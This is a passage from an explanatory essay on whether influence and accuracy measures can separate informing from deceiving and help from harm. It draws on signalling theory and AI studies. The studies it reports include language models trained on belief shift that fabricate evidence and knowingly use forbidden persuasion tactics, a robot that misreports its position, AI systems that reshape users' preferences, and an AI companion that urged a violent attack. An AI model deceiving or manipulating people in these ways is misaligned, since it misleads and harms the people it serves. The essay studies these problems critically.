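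Adding a second term to the reward reduced the problem. Another language model, given the case's evidence, checked each game for the 11 unacceptable strategies, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each one it used. Human reviewers of 30 games agreed with this checker's verdicts 95% of the time. After 200 training steps, the two main models used 57% and 55% fewer unacceptable strategies per game than at the start. Their belief shifts grew by only about a quarter, much less than without the penalty. The best compromise combined the penalty with a list of permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt and initial training on clean examples from a stronger model. This cut unacceptable strategies by 72% and 61%, while belief shifts grew by 31% and 49%.

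The other remedies did little on their own. The list and the clean examples helped at first, but training on belief shift soon undid most of the improvement. Sometimes a model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. Teaching the models to recognise fabricated claims made them nearly perfect at recognising them but barely changed their behaviour. The penalty worked better because it changed what the models were rewarded for, but it required the evidence list and a judgment about which strategies are acceptable, which no influence score contains.

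### Why the two experiments disagree

Jaques and colleagues rewarded influence and got useful signals, while Wei and colleagues rewarded belief shift and got invented evidence. The most important difference between the games is the listener. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest kept learning, so a listener that followed a misleading symbol lost apples and could learn to disregard it. In the Old Bailey experiment, only the prosecutor learned. The juror received no reward for a correct verdict and carried nothing over between cases. It was also told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but that whatever he revealed "is always true".

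That juror was free to ignore the prosecutor only in the sense that nothing forced it to believe him. Its stubbornness didn't protect it either. A listener who underreacts to evidence is safe from exploitation if the strength of the evidence is fixed, but a prosecutor who can invent evidence can respond to a higher standard of proof by inventing more. The models did fabricate more against the stubborn juror.

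We can tell from the numbers alone that something was wrong with the juror's beliefs. If a Bayesian listener understands her source and her prior is correct, her beliefs after the message must average to her belief before it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. Their judge ends at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four, which averages to the 30% she started with. With such a listener, the average belief shift is zero however skilled the sender is, so a reward based on it would also be zero. The stubborn juror's average went from 10% to 96%. Some of that rise might have been justified if far more than a tenth of the defendants were guilty, but much of it must have come from misplaced trust, because nearly every game included invented evidence.

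*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) comes close to isolating the effect of a listener that learns. The researchers first trained teams of simulated robots to share information and cooperate on three tasks. Two tasks required the robots to cover an area, and the third required them to reach their goals without blocking one another. The researchers then replaced one robot with a self-interested one and let it learn while the rest of the team stayed fixed. Finally, they let the team resume learning. The self-interested robot was rewarded for its own success at the task, so influence was only a means to that success.

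| Task | Team before | Team while fixed | Team after relearning | Self-interested robot, team fixed | Self-interested robot, team relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering an area | 67.1 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Covering one side | 52.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 8.9 | 27.1 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Against a fixed team, the self-interested robot's average reward more than doubled in every task when it could send messages. When Blumenkamp and Prorok decoded the messages, they found that this robot misreported where it had been, while its teammates reported truthfully. Once the team could learn again, it recovered most of its losses, and the self-interested robot earned less on average than it had without messages. In a version where the robots didn't compete for anything, its messages made no difference to the results.

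This supports the free-listener argument within limits. Listeners that learn from their losses can neutralise a manipulative sender, at least when the sender's policy stays fixed. Blumenkamp and Prorok left continued adaptation by both sides for later work. A sender that keeps adapting might find new lies as quickly as the team learns to discount the old ones.

To learn whether to trust a speaker, the listener must also eventually find out the truth. The traveller discovers a lie when she reaches the river and sees no bridge. A juror who convicts an innocent man may never find out that he was innocent, and then she would not learn from a hundred more trials whether to trust the prosecutor.

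## Can comparing beliefs with the truth separate informing from deceiving?

Comparing the traveller's beliefs with the truth does separate the honest guide from the liar. Someone who already knows which bridge is standing can check at the fork whether the guide's words have moved her beliefs towards that fact or away from it. The accuracy gain measures this movement in bits:

G = log₂( q(ω) / p(ω) ),

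where ω is the true state of the world, p(ω) is the probability the target gave it before the influencer acted, and q(ω) is the probability she gives it afterwards. A gain of one bit means that her probability for the truth has doubled, and a loss of one bit means that it has halved.

The traveller starts at 50% for each bridge. Suppose she comes to believe whatever the guide tells her with 90% confidence. If he tells the truth, her probability for the true state rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.848 bits. If he lies, it falls to 0.1, a loss of 2.322 bits. His influence score is 0.531 bits in both cases. Calculating this gain or loss requires knowing the target's beliefs and the true state of the world, while the influence score requires neither. In an experiment the researcher usually sets the true state, but elsewhere somebody has to find it out.

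### When the target understands the sender

Lies can make the target's beliefs less accurate even if she trusts people exactly as much as she should. If one guide in five is a liar and the traveller knows it, she gives 80% credence to what any guide says. She then gains 0.678 bits from an honest guide and loses 1.322 bits to a liar. Since four in five guides are honest, her average gain is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits.

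That average can never be negative for a Bayesian target who knows how the sender chooses his messages. If her prior is also correct, her belief after message m is p(ω | m), and her expected gain is

E[G] = Σ p(ω, m) · log₂( p(ω | m) / p(ω) ), summed over ω and m.

This is the definition of the mutual information between message and state, which is never negative. A wrong prior adds a second term, the KL divergence between the messages' actual frequencies and those she expected. That term is also never negative, so the conclusion still holds.

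Now suppose she misreads the sender, so that her belief after message m is q(ω | m) instead. With a correct prior, her average gain on hearing m is

D( p(ω | m) ‖ p(ω) ) − D( p(ω | m) ‖ q(ω | m) ).

The first divergence is the information that somebody who understands the sender gains from the message, and the second is the information lost by misunderstanding him. Somebody who knows that the liar always lies gains one bit from his word. The traveller who gives him 90% credence loses 3.322 bits by misreading him, for a net loss of 2.322 bits. A target who systematically loses accuracy must therefore be misreading the sender.

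Such misreading can last. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models a population of senders who report a coin toss truthfully or falsely and a population of receivers who believe or disbelieve them. A sender wins when the receiver gets the toss wrong, and players copy more successful players in their own role. In an infinite population, lying and believing rise and fall in endless cycles. In a finite one, chance eventually eliminates all but one strategy in each role, which can leave every sender lying and every receiver believing. The receivers then lose every round but keep believing, because there is no disbeliever left to copy. This lasts only if no receiver tries disbelief at random, since one who did would win and be copied.

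### Skyrms's definition of deception

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a definition of deception that would also cover fireflies and bacteria, which may have no beliefs or intentions. He used sender–receiver games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver then chooses an act. A signal's meaning comes only from the pattern of states in which senders use it.

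In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. He counts misinformation as deception if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that the benefit to the sender plays the role that intention plays in the traditional definition. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, selection or learning will reinforce it, so the misleading is not accidental.

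They object to the clause in Skyrms's definition of misinformation about raising the probability of a false state. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of them is the wrong cup, so the definition counts the sight of the empty cup as misinformation, even though you have learned something and the accuracy gain is 0.585 bits.

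The clause matters in one of Skyrms's own games, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic in equal numbers, and each signals to a male, who chooses where to mate. With an amphibious female, the beach is worth 10 to her and 8 to him, while the water is worth 2 to her and 10 to him. If terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, he does best to choose the beach when he receives it. By Skyrms's definition the amphibious female deceives him, because her signal makes "terrestrial" more probable, and she does better and he does worse than if he knew her type. But he has concluded only that she isn't aquatic, which is true. Skyrms used a variant of this game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception could be stable. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) replies that the receivers in that variant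 are less well informed than they could have been, but not misled.

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They still require that the sender benefit, but not that the receiver lose, since people are sometimes deceived for their own good. Under their definition, the mating game can still involve deception. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females have separate signals, but each kind uses the other's signal two times in nine. When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the male's probability for her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, a loss of 0.585 bits. No female can do better by changing her habits, so the practice persists. The male chooses the beach after either signal, so her choice of signal doesn't affect what he does, but it changes the accuracy of his beliefs by 1.8 bits.

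The accuracy gain uses the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the true state. The main alternative, the Brier rule, adds up the squared errors for every state, so it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the false ones. The two rules always agree on whether accuracy has improved when there are two possible states, but they can disagree when there are three. If a signal raises the probability of the true state from 33% to 35% and concentrates the other 65% on a single false state, accuracy improves slightly under the logarithmic rule but clearly worsens under the Brier rule. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the rules, and look for examples on which all the proposed rules agree.

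### Fireflies and the rival definitions

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males who respond. Suppose that a male normally has an 8% chance of having a mate nearby and a 2% chance of having a predator nearby, and that after a flash these chances are 80% and 20%. When the flash comes from a predator, it makes the true state, a predator nearby, ten times as probable. The male is then 3.32 bits more accurate, even though he is about to be eaten.

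Fallis and Lewis accept the consequence that the flash is not deceptive once the males' responses have adjusted to how often predators send it, though they think it was deceptive when the mimicry was new. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates the underlying puzzle with a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time. We could say that the word means "dog" and he sometimes lies, or that it means "probably a dog, possibly a tree" and he never does. In a sender–receiver game, a signal's meaning is the change it makes to the receiver's probabilities, which favours the second reading. *Animal deception and the content of signals*, also by Fallis and Lewis, gives a different account of what signals mean, by which mimicry does mislead its victims.

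In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) regards the firefly as a serious problem for the accuracy test, because biologists treat mimicry as a core example of deception. He also doubts that anyone could apply a scoring rule to wild animals, especially while philosophers disagree about which rule is correct. His own definition depends on why the receiver responds as it does. A signal is deceptive if it triggers behaviour that exists because it benefits the receiver in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable, and if the sender's strategy persists partly because of that behaviour's effects. Male fireflies approach flashes because this leads them to mates, and the predator exploits this response. A signal that is vague only because the sender has no better one isn't deceptive, since the response benefits the receiver in every situation where the sender uses the signal.

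Birch's definition classifies the guides sensibly. The traveller follows directions because following true ones has helped in the past, and the liar exploits that. But applying the definition requires knowing how the target came to respond as she does, and nobody can work that out from her beliefs before and after the message.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, suggested instead that the deceptive uses of a signal are those that would undermine it if they became more common. Fallis and Lewis return to the mating game for counterexamples. Amphibious females could send the terrestrial signal every time, and males who received it would still choose the beach. But if these females sent their own signal more than eight times in nine, males would respond to it by choosing the water. So Godfrey-Smith's account would count the truthful use as deceptive but not the misleading one.

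The comparison also depends on whose probabilities we use. Birch points out that Skyrms uses the objective probabilities given the signal, not the receiver's degrees of belief. If a guide always names the wrong bridge, the objective probability of the truth given his words is 1, so by Skyrms's definition he informs the traveller perfectly. He misinforms only if we pool him with the honest guides who use the same words. Gregory McWhirter's definition makes that comparison with other senders explicit. It counts a signal as misused when it shifts the probabilities differently coming from this kind of sender than from the average sender. Birch objects that, by this definition, a sender who has found a way to convey more than the average also misuses the signal, which is why McWhirter has to add that the sender gains and the receiver loses. For a human target, it seems simpler to ask her what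 she believes.

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, accepts that misleading signals that benefit the sender capture much of what we mean by deception, but denies that they are always exploitative. He considers an arrangement in Skyrms's game halfway between the sender's best and the receiver's best. The sender averages 7.3 points out of a possible 10, and the receiver 9.3. Yet one signal lowers the probability of the true state from 33% to 30% when an amphibious female sends it. She benefits, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and it is misleading by every standard scoring rule. Martínez argues that we should judge the whole system of signals and responses together with its payoffs, which would make one negative accuracy gain weak evidence of exploitation.

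### Mistakes, half-truths and selected evidence

Suppose an honest guide has mixed up the two bridges. The traveller loses 2.322 bits, the same as with the liar. If a liar has mixed them up and tries to send her the wrong way, she gains 0.848 bits. The accuracy gain measures how the accuracy of her beliefs changed, whereas deceiving, as defined earlier, also requires that the influencer acted deliberately.

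Benefit to the sender is a rough substitute for that. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, revealing the truth would earn her nothing, and an uninformative signal would earn her 12. She benefits from misleading the receiver by Skyrms's standard, which compares her payoff with what she would have earned by revealing the truth. But she would have earned more from the uninformative signal, so her lie may have been a mistake.

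The accuracy gain handles half-truths more easily than a rule against false statements does. The guide truthfully says that he crossed the east bridge last week, but doesn't mention that a flood has since carried it away. If this makes the traveller 90% confident in the east bridge, she loses 2.322 bits, although he has said nothing false. Skyrms also called the firefly's flash a "half-truth", and Godfrey-Smith answered that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". The accuracy gain is consistent with his distinction, since the flash correctly narrows down the possibilities, while the guide's remark leaves the traveller further from the truth.

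Passing on only some of the genuine evidence can have the same effect. Suppose the east bridge is gone, and three people have independently told the guide about it, each of whom is right two times in three. Two said it was gone and one said it was standing. The guide passes on only the favourable report. If the traveller doesn't know about the others, her probability that the bridge is standing rises from 50% to 67%, and she loses 0.585 bits. Hearing all three reports would have gained her 0.415 bits. If she knows that he passes on one favourable report whenever he has any, her probability should rise only to 58%, and her loss shrinks to 0.244 bits.

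If a guide knows which bridge is out and says nothing, the traveler's accuracy gain is zero. One could count his silence as a loss by comparing it with full disclosure, which would have given her one bit. According to Fallis and Lewis, most philosophers would say he is keeping her in the dark, which they distinguish from deceiving her.

### Threats and physical help

The bully's threat can improve the traveller's beliefs far more than the honest guide's directions do. Before he speaks, she thinks there is a 1% chance that he will set a dog on anyone who takes the east road. Afterwards she thinks the chance is 90%. If he means it, she gains log₂(0.9/0.01), or 6.49 bits. If he is bluffing, the truth is that no dog will come. Her probability for that falls from 99% to 10%, so she loses 3.31 bits.

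Accuracy therefore separates a bluff from a sincere threat, but not a sincere threat from a warning. A passer-by who tells her about somebody else's vicious dog on the east road could also raise her estimate from 1% to 90%, giving the same 6.49 bits. Unlike the passer-by, the bully decides what the dog does. Her low estimate may have been correct until he made his plan. If so, he first made her situation worse and then told her about it accurately.

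Physical help may leave beliefs unchanged. The guide who clears a fallen tree from the traveller's road without her knowledge changes none of her beliefs, so his accuracy gain is zero on every question. A saboteur she never suspects, who drags a tree onto the road, also has an accuracy gain of zero on every question. The shoveller does show her which road is clear of snow, but unless she guesses why he chose it, she still gives each bridge a 50% chance of standing. His accuracy gain about the bridges is therefore zero, even though he usually gets her to the standing bridge.

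### Negative information about an act

Skyrms uses pointwise mutual information to measure what a signal conveys about states and, as Martínez notes, about acts. A negative value for the true state means that the signal made the truth less probable. For an act, a negative value isn't evidence of deception, because it means only that the target did something unexpected given the signal.

Suppose the traveller always believes the guide with 90% confidence, but one time in ten wanders down the other road anyway. Two different quantities then take the same pair of values:

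| Guide | Road she takes | Pointwise information about her act | Accuracy gain about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The one he favours | +0.848 | +0.848 |
| Honest | The other | −2.322 | +0.848 |
| Liar | The one he favours | +0.848 | −2.322 |
| Liar | The other | −2.322 | −2.322 |

In the second row, the traveller's beliefs became more accurate, but the guide's words would have led an observer who heard them to predict the wrong route for her. In the third row, the observer predicted her route well because the traveller believed a lie.

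Local transfer entropy carries the same risk. It is the value of transfer entropy at a single step, calculated as the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the target's actual next act given both agents' pasts, divided by its probability given the target's past alone. Researchers sometimes call the source "misinformative" when this value is negative, meaning that the source's past would mislead someone forecasting the target's act. This doesn't show that the source deceived the target, because the formula includes neither the target's beliefs nor the facts they concern.

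### Measuring belief change in language models

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a measure that compares a listener's beliefs with the truth. One language model, the speaker, talks to another, the listener, whose instructions give it no reason to suspect deception. They do one of four tasks: arranging a house showing, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation, or bargaining over items. In the house task, the truth is a list of five facts, such as whether there is a garage. A language model estimates what the listener believes about each fact before and after the conversation. "Belief misalignment" is the increase in the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts, divided by the number of the speaker's turns.

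Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and the researchers compared their ratings with five automatic measures:

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive a model finds each statement, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception count | Share of statements a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
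| Deceptive regret | Size of the belief changes, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | Change in distance from the facts | 0.788 |

Deceptive regret is in effect an influence score on beliefs, and it performed almost as well as the best measure without using the truth. This is probably because these speakers often had a reason to mislead, so large belief changes tended to be bad. It should do much worse among honest teachers. With only 60 conversations, the gap between 0.738 and 0.788 could also be due to chance.

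Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a penalty in training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house task. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. The reward for task success also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. This is a loss of about a quarter, though the researchers regard it as insignificant. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations reduced the misalignment score less, to 0.25, and left the reward at 0.52. Telling a model to be honest was unreliable. A much larger Llama model with that instruction scored 0.75 on misalignment.

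Unlike the logarithmic rule, adding up plain distances from the truth can reward a speaker for overstating. If the evidence justifies 60% confidence in a claim, the expected distance is smallest when the listener is 100% confident. This does no harm in the house task, because the seller knows the facts for certain, but it would matter for a doctor or a weather forecaster, who often can't be certain.

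The experiment also treated the facts as unrelated to one another. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that when facts are related, a buyer may infer one from another. If a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, the buyer may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms, which is what she needs. If a seller falsely says that a small house is big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. The lie then makes her beliefs less accurate about size but more accurate about what she cares about. The researchers left such cases out because human raters would have found them hard to judge.

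Whether a conversation improved the buyer's beliefs therefore depends on how much each question counts, and a seller can easily exploit any measure that counts them equally. Suppose she starts at 50% on every question and becomes 90% confident in whatever the seller tells her. He tells her truthfully that the house has a garage, a basement and no backyard, and falsely that the neighbourhood is quiet. The three truths raise her total accuracy by 2.544 bits and the lie lowers it by 2.322, a net gain of 0.222 bits. By plain distance, one truth is enough to cancel the lie. If quiet is the only thing she wants in a house, he has deceived her about the one fact that mattered to her, yet both totals improve.

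## Can a score that uses the target's own goals tell help from harm?

A score that uses the target's own goals can tell help from harm, at least when the influence doesn't change those goals. It works in the house buyer's case because it weights each belief by the value to her of acting on it, so the seller's truths about things she doesn't care about can't offset his lie.

The simplest score of this kind is the change in the target's expected payoff,

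B = E[ u | act ] − E[ u | baseline ],

where u is what the outcome is worth to her. Suppose crossing the river is worth 1 to the traveller and failing to cross is worth 0. With no guide she reaches the standing bridge half the time, so her expected payoff is 0.5. The honest guide raises it to 0.9, which gives B = +0.4, and the liar lowers it to 0.1, which gives B = −0.4. The shoveller also scores +0.4, although he had no effect on the accuracy of her beliefs about the bridges. The bully scores 0 if we count only crossings. Counting his dog as well raises the question of which baseline suits a threat. A positive score also leaves open whether the influencer used honest means.

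The baseline for a signed score has to be a reference state such as "no guide". If the baseline were an average over the influencer's own acts, as in Jaques and colleagues' work, every influencer's expected score would be zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Suppose a guide knows which bridge is out and tells the truth half the time. Compared with his average, each truth scores +0.4 and each lie −0.4, so his expected score is zero. A guide who always tells the truth also scores zero, because his only act is the average. KL divergences don't cancel out, because they are never negative.

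### Payoff measures with and without a sign

Using the target's payoffs doesn't guarantee that a measure separates benefit from harm. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define an influencer's impact on a target in a given situation as

max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where Q is the target's expected long-run return if the influencer performs act a and everyone else's current act stays fixed. Their state impact measurement averages this over what the agents do in one situation, and their total impact measurement averages it over situations too. Neither can be negative. If the east bridge is standing, a guide can give the traveller a 90% chance of crossing by telling the truth or a 10% chance by lying. His impact is therefore 0.8 whether he is honest or a liar, because the measure depends on what he could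 do to her and not on what he does.

Pieroth and colleagues tested the total measure in a game where three agents collect coins on a grid. Each coin belongs to one agent, but whoever picks it up earns a point. The owner loses two points if a lower-numbered agent takes its coin, so nobody can penalise agent 1. The estimates matched these rules. Agent 1 had a high impact on everyone, while agent 2 had a high impact on itself and agent 3 but little on agent 1. The measure is therefore useful for finding out who has power over whom. But an agent able to give others two points would also have a high impact, so the measure alone can't distinguish help from harm.

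Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, build the helpful direction into training rather than into the score. Their influence term is the squared gap between an estimate of each teammate's expected return and a target value, which is the teammate's next reward plus the discounted return expected after it. The term is never negative, and the influencer learns to make it small so that its teammates "can reach their goals faster".

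A small gap shows that the estimate agrees with the target value, but not that the teammate is doing well. If the influencer locked a teammate in a room where it could never earn anything, the estimate and the target value would both settle at zero, and so would the gap. The influencer's own reward discourages this in cooperative tasks. In one test, two agents had to work switches and doors to meet in a target room. They succeeded 68% of the time with Fayad and Ibrahim's method and 25% with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. Fayad and Ibrahim's method also rewarded unfamiliar combinations of actions, so the influence term may not explain the whole difference.

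*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) proposes a measure, the Value of Interaction, that can be positive or negative at each step. It compares the target's expected return with the expected return calculated without considering the influencer. An influencer raises the score by increasing the target's immediate reward or by making a valuable next state more likely, and lowers it by doing the reverse. The returns include internal rewards, which the designer adds to encourage exploration, so the score partly reflects the designer's goals for the target.

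### Scrambling what a system knows

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) offers two measures, one with a sign and one without, both calculated from the same experiment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from the mutual information between a system, such as an animal, and its environment. Semantic information is the part that affects whether the system continues to exist. To find that part, they scramble the system's information about its environment and see how this affects the system's survival.

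For example, suppose a bird's food is equally likely to be at place A or place B. The bird remembers which, and it has time to visit only one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's "viability" by its entropy, but this example uses the probability of survival, which they mention as an alternative, because it is easier to work with.

1. In the actual situation, memory and food always match, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The bird always eats, and its chance of survival is 1.
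2. Now give the bird a memory drawn at random, with no connection to where the food is. Each of the four combinations of memory and food has probability 1/4, the mutual information is zero, and the chance of survival is 1/2.
3. The value of the information is the difference, 1 − 1/2 = +1/2.

Suppose the bird also remembers whether the food is under an oak or a beech. The two are equally likely, and the type of tree makes no difference to finding the food. The mutual information is now 2 bits. Scrambling only the memory of the tree leaves the chance of survival at 1, but scrambling the memory of the place lowers it. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that preserves the actual chance of survival, so here it is 1 bit.

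A defective bird with the same memory always flies to the wrong place, so it never eats. With a scrambled memory it would eat half the time, so the value of its information is −1/2. Its semantic information is still 1 bit, because this measure counts every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms the bird.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own model has five locations. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and can eat from one location away. It therefore doesn't matter to the agent which of the three central locations holds the food, and only 1.37 of its 2.32 bits are semantic. They compare it with an agent that moves away from food:

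| Agent | Mutual information | Semantic information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards food | 2.32 bits | 1.37 bits | +22.1 bits |
| Moves away from food | 2.32 bits | 1.37 bits | −13.7 bits |

The values are in bits because viability here is negative entropy. Death has high entropy, since an organism's parts can be arranged in far more ways when it is dead than when it is alive.

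We can scramble the traveller's guides in the same way, by making their acts independent of which bridge is standing. She then crosses half the time, so the value of information is +0.4 for the honest guide and the shoveller and −0.4 for the liar. It is 0 for the bully because he already chooses by tossing a coin. It stays at 0 even if his dog bites her, because scrambling removes the information in his act but not the dog. The value of information is therefore narrower than B, which compares her whole situation with having no guide.

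### Counterfactual harm

A single signed number can also miss harm when a larger benefit outweighs it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise recovery from 50% to 80%, so B is +0.3 for each. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have survived without it.

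Their definition follows a standard account in philosophy, by which an act harms someone if she would have been better off had it not happened. Let y be the actual outcome of act a, and y* the outcome that a default action, here no treatment, would have produced. The harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{ 0, U(y*) − U(y) }, summed over y*,

where U is the patient's utility. The benefit reverses the subtraction. Neither can be negative, and Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility, which is B with the default action as the baseline.

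| Treatment | Recovery | Expected benefit | Expected harm | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

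This finer distinction requires a causal model, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. In the example of the honest guide, one traveller in ten fails to reach the standing bridge despite his directions. If all of these travellers would also have failed without him, he causes no harm and his expected benefit is 0.4. If all of them would have crossed without him, his expected harm is 0.1 and his expected benefit is 0.5. The action probabilities are the same in both cases, so they determine B but not the harm.

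The default action matters too. It might be a placebo when judging a drug, or the usual standard of care when judging a negligent doctor. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition based on causation and adds a default utility, a benchmark for how well off the person should be. If the benchmark is that travellers get across, a guide who silently watches the traveller walk towards a missing bridge may count as harming her.

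### When nobody knows the target's goals

All of these scores require knowing the target's goals, and a mistake about those goals can make help score as harm, or the reverse. If the traveller has come to photograph the wrecked bridge, the shoveller's score changes from +0.4 to −0.4, even though he clears the same road and she takes it just as often.

In a simulation the rewards are part of the program, so the remaining problem is estimation. Pieroth and colleagues prove that the error in the resulting impact is at most twice the largest error in the estimate of the target's return. The same bound applies to B, which is also a difference between two estimates. The traveller's payoff changes by 0.4, so we can trust the sign if each estimate is within 0.2 of the truth. Small mistakes about goals therefore don't matter much when the effect is large.

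One could infer people's goals from their choices, but the influence being studied may have changed those choices. Asking people whether they found the influence helpful is also unreliable. In a study of personalised AI advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people's behaviour changed while their evaluations of the AI did not detectably improve or decline. However, those whose advice was personalised using their context did report feeling more influenced. The paper contrasts this with sycophantic AI, which users trust and prefer even when its advice makes their intentions less constructive. Favourable ratings are therefore poor evidence of benefit, and unchanged ratings don't rule out influence.

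Kolchinsky and Wolpert use continued existence as a minimal goal, since almost any other goal requires it, so they don't need a detailed list of goals. They concede that the scientist still chooses the viability function. Survival is also too coarse for most human cases. The liar sends the traveller on a wasted walk but doesn't endanger her life, so he would score zero on a survival measure.

### When influence changes the goals

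The hardest problem arises when an influencer changes what the target wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the problem remains even if we know exactly what the target wants at every moment and how each act would change those wants.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, he values each showing at −100. Once converted, he values each at +100. Suppose the system shows him three:

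| Whose goals we use | Total value |
|---|---|
| Bob's before the first showing | −300 |
| Bob's after he is converted | +300 |
| Bob's at each moment | +100 |

The numbers don't justify judging the influence only by the original Bob's goals, because they could equally describe a pupil who dreads piano lessons and comes to love music. Carroll and colleagues also note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. A payoff score therefore has a version of the influence score's problem, because the same numbers can describe acts that we judge differently.

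Always using the initial goals also has problems. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Judged by his initial goals, the assistant should keep encouraging him forever. Using initial goals can also keep people from changing. If a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a user who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

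Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose goals count, and find a weakness in each:

| Goals that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Can reward making the target easier to please |
| Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those held at the start | Can entrench old goals or produce Derek's misery |
| Those the target would have had without the system | Rules out improving on the natural course, and Derek's case remains |
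| Those held at each moment, with no influence on goals allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Those held at each moment, looking one step ahead | Can reward clickbait, whose cost in lost trust comes later |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and the target may still end up hating the result |
| Every set the target could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last row is a test called unambiguous desirability. A system passes if its action is at least as good as inaction under every set of goals the target could come to have. This works well when the target would judge the action the same way whichever goals she came to have. The guide who gets the traveller across the river passes if she would want to cross however he changed her other tastes. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes.

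Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this test makes inaction always acceptable and would often recommend it. Inaction does always pass, but Carroll and colleagues also reject a policy if another passing policy is better by some set of goals and worse by none, so inaction survives only where nothing improves on it. But where the possible selves disagree, the test may well forbid both a good teacher and a cult recruiter.

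Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how much and how fast a system may change someone's preferences. At each step they measure the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline policy, and they cap both that distance and its sum over time. Like an influence score, this distance has no sign, so it could be the same for a teacher who gets a student to love science and a recruiter who gets her to love a cult.

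Their other constraints have to separate such cases. One requires that the target's factual errors not be expected to grow, which would count against a recruiter who relies on false claims. Another requires that she endorse what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with, but a successful recruiter's victim would meet that requirement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that such endorsement is weak evidence because someone whose goals have drifted experiences the change as a shift in her authentic preferences. It cites the case of a 19-year-old man who, urged on by an AI companion, went to the Queen's residence with a crossbow to kill her.

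Kanwal and Tran also want a system to protect people's future options when their goals are uncertain, which brings in measures of control that don't depend on goals. They acknowledge that their constraints rest on moral choices, including the choice of baseline. A baseline of no intervention suits the aim of limiting manipulation, but it can protect an addiction. For educational software, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. So even a complete record of what someone wanted and when would not settle whether changing their goals helped them.

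### Expected and actual benefit

Good directions can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose that where the traveller goes with the honest guide's help is independent of where she would have gone alone. Before she sets out, the expected benefit of his help is 0.45 and the expected harm is 0.05. If she ends up at the missing bridge, the benefit is zero and the harm is 0.5, the probability that she would have crossed without him. Richens and colleagues define both expected benefit and harm, and benefit and harm given the outcome, because choosing an act and assessing its consequences are different tasks.

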